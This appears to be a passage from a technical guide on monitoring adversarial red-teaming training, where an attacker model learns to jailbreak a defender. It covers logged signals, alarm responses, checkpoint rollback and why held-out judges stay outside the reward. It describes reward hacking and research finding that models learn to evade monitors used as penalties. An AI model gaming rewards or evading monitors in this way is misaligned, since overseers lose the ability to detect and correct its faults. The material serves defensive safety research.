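|---|---|
| Every step | Perplexity percentiles; faithfulness for harmful and harmless seeds separately; attacker refusals and format errors; phrase overlap and token entropy; each reward term by role and type of prompt; groups with tied rewards; refusals in the training batch |
| Every 25 steps | Tactics of 200 attacks on fixed seeds; refusals on ordinary, alarming-sounding and disguised harmless prompts; graded answers to 100 harmless prompts; held-out judge's verdicts on 200 answers; ASR of saved attacks; 10 exchanges read by a person |
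| Every checkpoint | Current attacker against the original model and an outside model; tests of general ability; 50 random exchanges read by a person, plus a few from the largest cluster and from disputed verdicts |

The response should depend on how much damage another 25 steps could do. A brief loss of diversity does little harm, so training can continue while someone reads the attacks. If the judges begin to disagree, the models may train on wrong verdicts at every further step, so a pause is worth the lost time.

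| Alarm | First response | If the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or unfaithful attacks | Look: read the flagged attacks | Change the reward so that invalid attacks earn nothing |
| Attacker refusals | Look: find when they began | Roll back the attacker and remove its refusals before resuming |
| Fewer tactics | Look: compare a longer window | Pause, then reward new tactics or add other defenders |
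| More refusals of harmless requests | Look: read the new refusals and test the reserve prompts | Roll back and add harmless seeds like the refused ones |
| Falling helpfulness grades | Look: check length and detail | Change the reward to include answer quality |
| Growing gap between judges | Pause: have people label the disputed answers | Roll back and change the judge |
| Old attacks work again | Look: repeat the test with new answers | Add old attacks to training |
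| Attacker weaker than the untrained model | Pause: check its attacks for refusals and lost intent | Roll back the attacker to a stronger checkpoint |

Two of these responses assume that attacker and defender have separate weights. With shared weights, rolling back the attacker also undoes the defender's progress, so training the attacker on its own for a while may be better.

The last checkpoint before an alarm may already be affected. In the invented run, a developer who waited for the alarm from the saved attacks at step 150 and then resumed from step 100 would get an attacker that had already lost half its tactics. The right checkpoint is the latest one at which the signals that confirmed the failure and any earlier warning signs were all normal, which is step 50 in this run.

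Resuming from an earlier checkpoint without changing anything usually leads to the same failure. The new run may last longer by luck, as the spread in SimHack's repeated runs suggests, so developers can test a repair by resuming several times from the same checkpoint, with and without the change. If every repaired run fails later than all the unrepaired ones, the repair probably helped.

### Why some signals must stay out of training

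Adding a signal to the reward can help fix the problem it revealed, but it makes the signal less useful as an alarm. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. At first, a higher score usually comes with better behaviour, but further training favours any output that raises the score, including kinds that its designers didn't anticipate.

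Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models learned to evade monitors used as penalties, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up. A held-out judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers could therefore stop being useful soon after a developer adds it to the reward.

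Retraining the judge on the new tricks doesn't fully solve the problem either. The survey warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots, and the score then looks stable even though the fault remains.

A stopping rule puts much less pressure on a signal than a reward does, because it affects a few decisions rather than every update, but it still introduces a bias. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true refusal rate of 5%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1.4 points. The lowest of the 20 readings will be about 2.4% on average. A developer who chooses that checkpoint and reports its score will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Measuring the checkpoint again on the reserve prompts would give about 5%.

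Adjusting the settings from run to run until no alarm goes off has the same effect, and it can favour settings that fail in ways the alarms miss.

Developers should therefore decide before the first run which measurements to reward and which to hold out. It is reasonable to reward faithfulness, readability and tactic variety, since the attacker may drift without those rewards. Developers should not use the held-out judge, the reserve prompts, a set of unused attacks or the human reading to compute the reward or choose settings. They can use these signals to decide when to stop a run, but they then need new data to evaluate the checkpoint they keep.

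Once a signal becomes part of the reward, detecting failures requires another signal that is not. Wallace and colleagues give invalid attacks a reward of zero, which gives the attacker an incentive to fool their automatic validity checks, so they also inspect attacks by hand. The *DACE* team could use a separate classifier to check its attacker's declared tactics because the classifier's labels were never part of the reward.
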